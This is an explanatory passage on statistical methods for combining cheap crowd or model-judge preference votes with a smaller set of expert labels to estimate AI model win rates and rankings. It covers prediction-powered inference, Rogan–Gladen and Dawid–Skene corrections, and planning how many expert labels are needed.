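In an invented example, 2,000 crowd votes give A a win rate of 58%. The crowd and the experts also judge 200 further items.

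| | Crowd prefers A | Crowd prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer A | 83 | 19 | 102 |
| Experts prefer B | 31 | 67 | 98 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

On these items the crowd gives A 57% and the experts give it 51%. The gap is −6 points, so the corrected win rate is 52%. Its variance has one part from each sample:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n} \approx \frac{0.244}{2000} + \frac{0.246}{200} \approx 0.00135 .$$

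The square root gives a standard error of 3.7 points. But the 200 expert labels alone would give 51% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding 2,000 crowd votes makes the estimate less precise.

The crowd and the experts disagree on 50 items, 31 in one direction and 19 in the other. This imbalance produces the six-point gap, but chance could easily have produced a different split. In a close contest, this full correction beats the expert labels alone only if the two groups disagree on fewer than about a quarter of the items.

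### Giving the crowd less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the cheap votes a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)} .$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the experts' win rate for A, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the crowd's win rates on the large and small samples. A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 leaves only the experts' win rate.

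Written this way, the estimate starts from the experts' 51% and uses the crowd's votes only to check whether the experts' items were typical. The crowd preferred A one percentage point more often on the large sample than on the experts' items, which suggests that those items were slightly unfavourable to A. Multiplying this difference by the best weight in the example, about 0.46, raises the estimate for A by about 0.46 points, to 51.5%.

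If $\rho$ is the correlation between crowd and expert verdicts, the variance with the best weight is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right) .$$

The correlation in the example is 0.50, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points.

| Method | A's win rate | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd votes, uncorrected | 58% | 1.1 points | – |
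| Expert labels alone | 51% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Full correction | 52% | 3.7 points | 185 |
| Tuned correction | 51.5% | 3.1 points | 260 |

The crowd votes are now worth about 60 extra expert labels. Collecting more would add almost nothing, because as $N$ grows, the equivalent total number of expert labels approaches $n/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 267 here.

After the correction, either model could be ahead, whereas the crowd's 58% alone would have made A the clear winner. The bias is also uncertain, because the six-point gap is only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

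Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that, with enough data, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the expert labels alone. Small samples are riskier because the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few expert labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that when labels follow a bell curve, tuning helps only above a minimum number of expert labels. If the cheap and expert labels are uncorrelated, the tuned estimate always does slightly worse than one that ignores the cheap labels.

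### Tests on model rankings

To correct a whole ranking, evaluators can apply the same idea to the Bradley–Terry fit. The computer normally looks for the scores $s$ that minimise a loss $L(s)$, which measures how badly the scores fit the votes. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, minimise

$$L_n^{\text{trusted}}(s) + \lambda\left[L_N^{\text{cheap}}(s) - L_n^{\text{cheap}}(s)\right]$$

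instead. They tested this on about 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 20 models. GPT-4o-mini supplied cheap verdicts on all of them, and the researchers used only a small random share of the human votes. The model's verdicts made those human votes worth 20% to 25% more, so 200 votes did the work of about 240 to 250. With other model judges the gain ranged from 20% to 35%.

Those gains are about what the variance formula predicts. In a close contest where a judge and the voters disagree on 28% to 30% of items, the correlation is roughly 0.4 to 0.45, and the gain can't exceed about 25%. Wedgwood's much newer judges disagreed with human votes about as often, so a better judge wouldn't necessarily save many more votes.

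In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) gave each of 12 models a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, as on Arena, and its worst is 12 minus the number that are clearly worse. The researchers used a confidence region for all 12 win rates together to decide which models were clearly better or worse.

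Each of 1,000 trials sampled 6,336 comparisons and ranked the models from all the human votes as a baseline, from GPT-4's verdicts alone, and from GPT-4's verdicts corrected with 990 human votes. With GPT-4 alone, the most likely rank differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. With the correction, it differed for 3. GPT-4 alone also gave narrower ranges of ranks, so its ranking looked more certain while being wrong more often. Correcting GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus worked better than using the 990 human votes by themselves, but correcting the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

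Both studies treated Arena votes as the truth and showed that evaluators can use them to correct a cheaper model judge. Neither tested using expert labels to correct votes, which Boyeau and colleagues suggest as another use. The mathematics is the same, but the gain could be smaller. If experts and users agreed 68% of the time, as in Search Arena, combining 200 expert labels with many user votes in a close contest would give at most the precision of about 230 expert labels alone.

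Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give another reason for modest expectations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using 414 to 494 Arena votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged every comparison, and a random 10% of the human votes were treated as known. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, 90% confidence intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts missed the human voters' win rate in all 1,000 random splits. With the tuned correction, the intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. However, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give ordinary intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the correction fixed the judges' bias but made the estimate no more precise than it would have been without them.

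When a new model has no trusted labels, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses the record of earlier models. For each of 73 Arena models, it compares the win rate from human votes with the win rate from an automatic rater that Arena trained. For example, if the human win rate minus the automatic one was between −4 and +6 points for most past models, a new model with an automatic win rate of 55% probably has a human win rate between 51% and 61%. This method could suit the provisional scores that Arena now gives new models. It assumes that the new model's gap resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the developer has trained the model to score well with automatic raters.

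### Correcting by error rates

An older correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs two accuracies: $q_A$, how often the crowd is right when A's answer is better, and $q_B$, how often it is right when B's is better. If the crowd's win rate for A is $w$, the true win rate is

$$\theta = \frac{w + q_B - 1}{q_A + q_B - 1} .$$

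Suppose crowd votes match expert labels 65% of the time when experts prefer model A and 85% of the time when they prefer model B. If the crowd prefers A in 45% of comparisons, the correction recovers the experts' rate of 60%: (0.45 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.60.

In this example, the crowd sided with A on 83 of the 102 items where experts preferred A (81%), and with B on 67 of the other 98 (68%). The formula corrects the crowd's 58% to 53%. But the standard error is about 6.4 points, so the result is only as precise as an estimate from 60 expert labels. The error is this large because the formula divides by about 0.5, which doubles every error in the estimated rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method is never more precise than even the untuned prediction-powered correction. In their Arena test, its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be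 useful for a win rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat using human labels alone. In a close contest with unlimited judge verdicts, a judge whose two accuracies are equal must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven model judges tested on Arena votes was accurate enough; Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval data.

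Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that the labelled items don't need the same mix of wins as the rest. Suppose the 200 expert labels came from prompts that suit A, and experts preferred A on 70% of them. With the same accuracies, the crowd would prefer A on about 66% of those items. The expert rate would then be 4 points above the crowd's instead of 6 below, so the full prediction-powered correction would raise the crowd's overall 58% to 62%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 53%.

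This correction works only if the crowd's error rates are the same from one set of items to another. Length bias makes that unlikely when the models differ. Voters who like long answers will often be wrong when the better answer is short, and how often that happens depends on the length of each model's answers.

Fiedler shows how badly shared error rates can fail, using biology questions with an answer key and two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate according to the answer key. The raw verdicts of one model judge put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both. A tuned prediction-powered correction with separate labels for each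 model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting $q_A + q_B - 1$ separately for each model, with confidence intervals. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A clear difference between models suggests that they should not share error rates, but detecting one requires labels for each model, which removes much of the saving. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between groups of items, which helps if the evaluator knows which groups matter.

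### Judging the annotators by each other

Both corrections need expert labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to do without them in 1979, for cases where several doctors assess the same patients. Applied to votes, their method works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their votes with that guess.
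3. Recalculate the probable truth for each item, giving reliable annotators more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Weighting annotators by accuracy can be much better than taking a simple majority vote. If annotators err independently, one who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. The method is good at finding careless annotators whose mistakes are random. It needs several people to judge each item, ideally the same people across many items. MultiPref at least has several judgements per item, but Arena's visitors mostly vote once on their own prompts.

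Estimating annotators' accuracy solely from their agreement with each other fails when they share a bias. Suppose ten people judge 100 items, and the longer answer is better on 70 of them. Nine people always choose the longer answer, so they are right 70% of the time. The tenth reads carefully and always chooses the better one. Because the nine agree with the majority on every item and the tenth agrees with it on only 70, the method estimates that the nine are 100% accurate and the careful reader is 70% accurate. Recruiting more people who always choose the longer answer would strengthen this wrong result.

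Model judges pose the same problem. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five model judges score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two judges run on local computers agreed with two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. DeShong and colleagues warn that all the judges could still be wrong in the same way, and that only independent expert grading, which they had not yet done, could reveal this. Checking agreement is still a cheap way to discard bad judges before paying experts.

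### Choosing what the experts judge

Prediction-powered inference requires the expert sample to represent the whole set of items, so the safest choice is to draw it at random. If experts label only disputed items, such as those where crowd workers split, they can settle those items, but the gap between crowd and expert labels may be quite different on the rest. Experts also need to check items on which the whole crowd agrees, because the agreement may come from a shared bias.

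Experts should label without seeing the crowd's votes, which may bias them towards the verdicts they are supposed to check. DeShong and colleagues plan to hide the judges' scores from their experts for this reason.

Evaluators can sample items for expert labeling unevenly, as long as they set each item's chance of selection beforehand and weight the labels to account for it, as Arena does with votes. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out which items should go to an expensive rater. It finds that the gain depends on how wrong the cheap rater is overall, how unevenly its errors are spread, and how much the expensive rater's verdicts vary.

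In an invented example, the two answers are similar in length on half the items and very different in length on the other half. The crowd and the experts disagree on 10% of the items in the first half and 40% in the second. The two models are nearly tied in both halves, and crowd votes are unlimited.

| Use of 200 expert labels | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|
| One weight for all crowd votes | 267 |
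| Separate weights, 100 labels in each half | 303 |
| Separate weights, 76 labels in the easy half and 124 in the hard half | 321 |

Most of the gain comes from trusting the crowd more where it is reliable. Moving expert labels to the hard half adds a little, but an evaluator who misjudged which half was hard would lose precision.

No correction can do better than the experts' own verdicts. If experts also favour long answers, even a perfect correction will reproduce their bias. Random mistakes by experts also pull win rates toward 50%. If each expert is right 82% of the time, as GDPval's agreement rate might imply, a model that really wins 60% of comparisons will appear to win about 56%.

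### How many expert labels

The number depends on how small a lead the evaluator needs to detect and how often the crowd disagrees with the experts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) plans the number of trusted labels from the correlation between cheap and trusted labels. In a close contest with disagreement rate $d$, that correlation is about $1 - 2d$. If the evaluator accepts a lead only when it is at least two standard errors, and crowd votes are unlimited, the number of expert labels is

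$$n \approx \frac{1-(1-2d)^2}{g^2} ,$$

where $g$ is the win rate's distance from 50%, so a win rate of 55% has $g = 0.05$.

| Crowd and experts disagree on | Labels to tell 55% from 50% | Labels to tell 52% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd votes | 400 | 2,500 |
| 30% of items | 336 | 2,100 |
| 25% | 300 | 1,875 |
| 20% | 256 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 144 | 900 |
| 5% | 76 | 475 |

These are minimum figures. A study of exactly this size has only about an even chance of detecting the lead, because its estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Raising that chance to 80% requires roughly twice as many labels.

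The evaluator usually won't know the disagreement rate in advance. If the true rate is 25%, a random pilot of 100 items would usually give an estimate between about 16% and 34%, which is precise enough to show whether crowd votes are worth using. The pilot labels can count towards the final sample.

With a fixed number of expert judgements, it is usually better to collect one per item on many items than several per item on fewer. If experts agree with each other 71% of the time in a close contest, 600 judgements spread over 600 items give a standard error of 2.0 points, while three judgements on each of 200 items give 2.8 points. Some overlap is still useful because evaluators need it to measure how reliable the experts are. Several experts per item also make sense when the evaluator needs the right verdict on each one, for example to test a model judge.

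A leaderboard needs expert labels for every model, because the crowd may overrate one and underrate another. With 20 models and 200 labels for each, experts would judge 2,000 comparisons, since each comparison covers two models. At GDPval's pace of over an hour each, that is at least a year of full-time work. An evaluator who can't afford that much work could label only the few models whose order matters most and mark the rest of the ranking as uncorrected.
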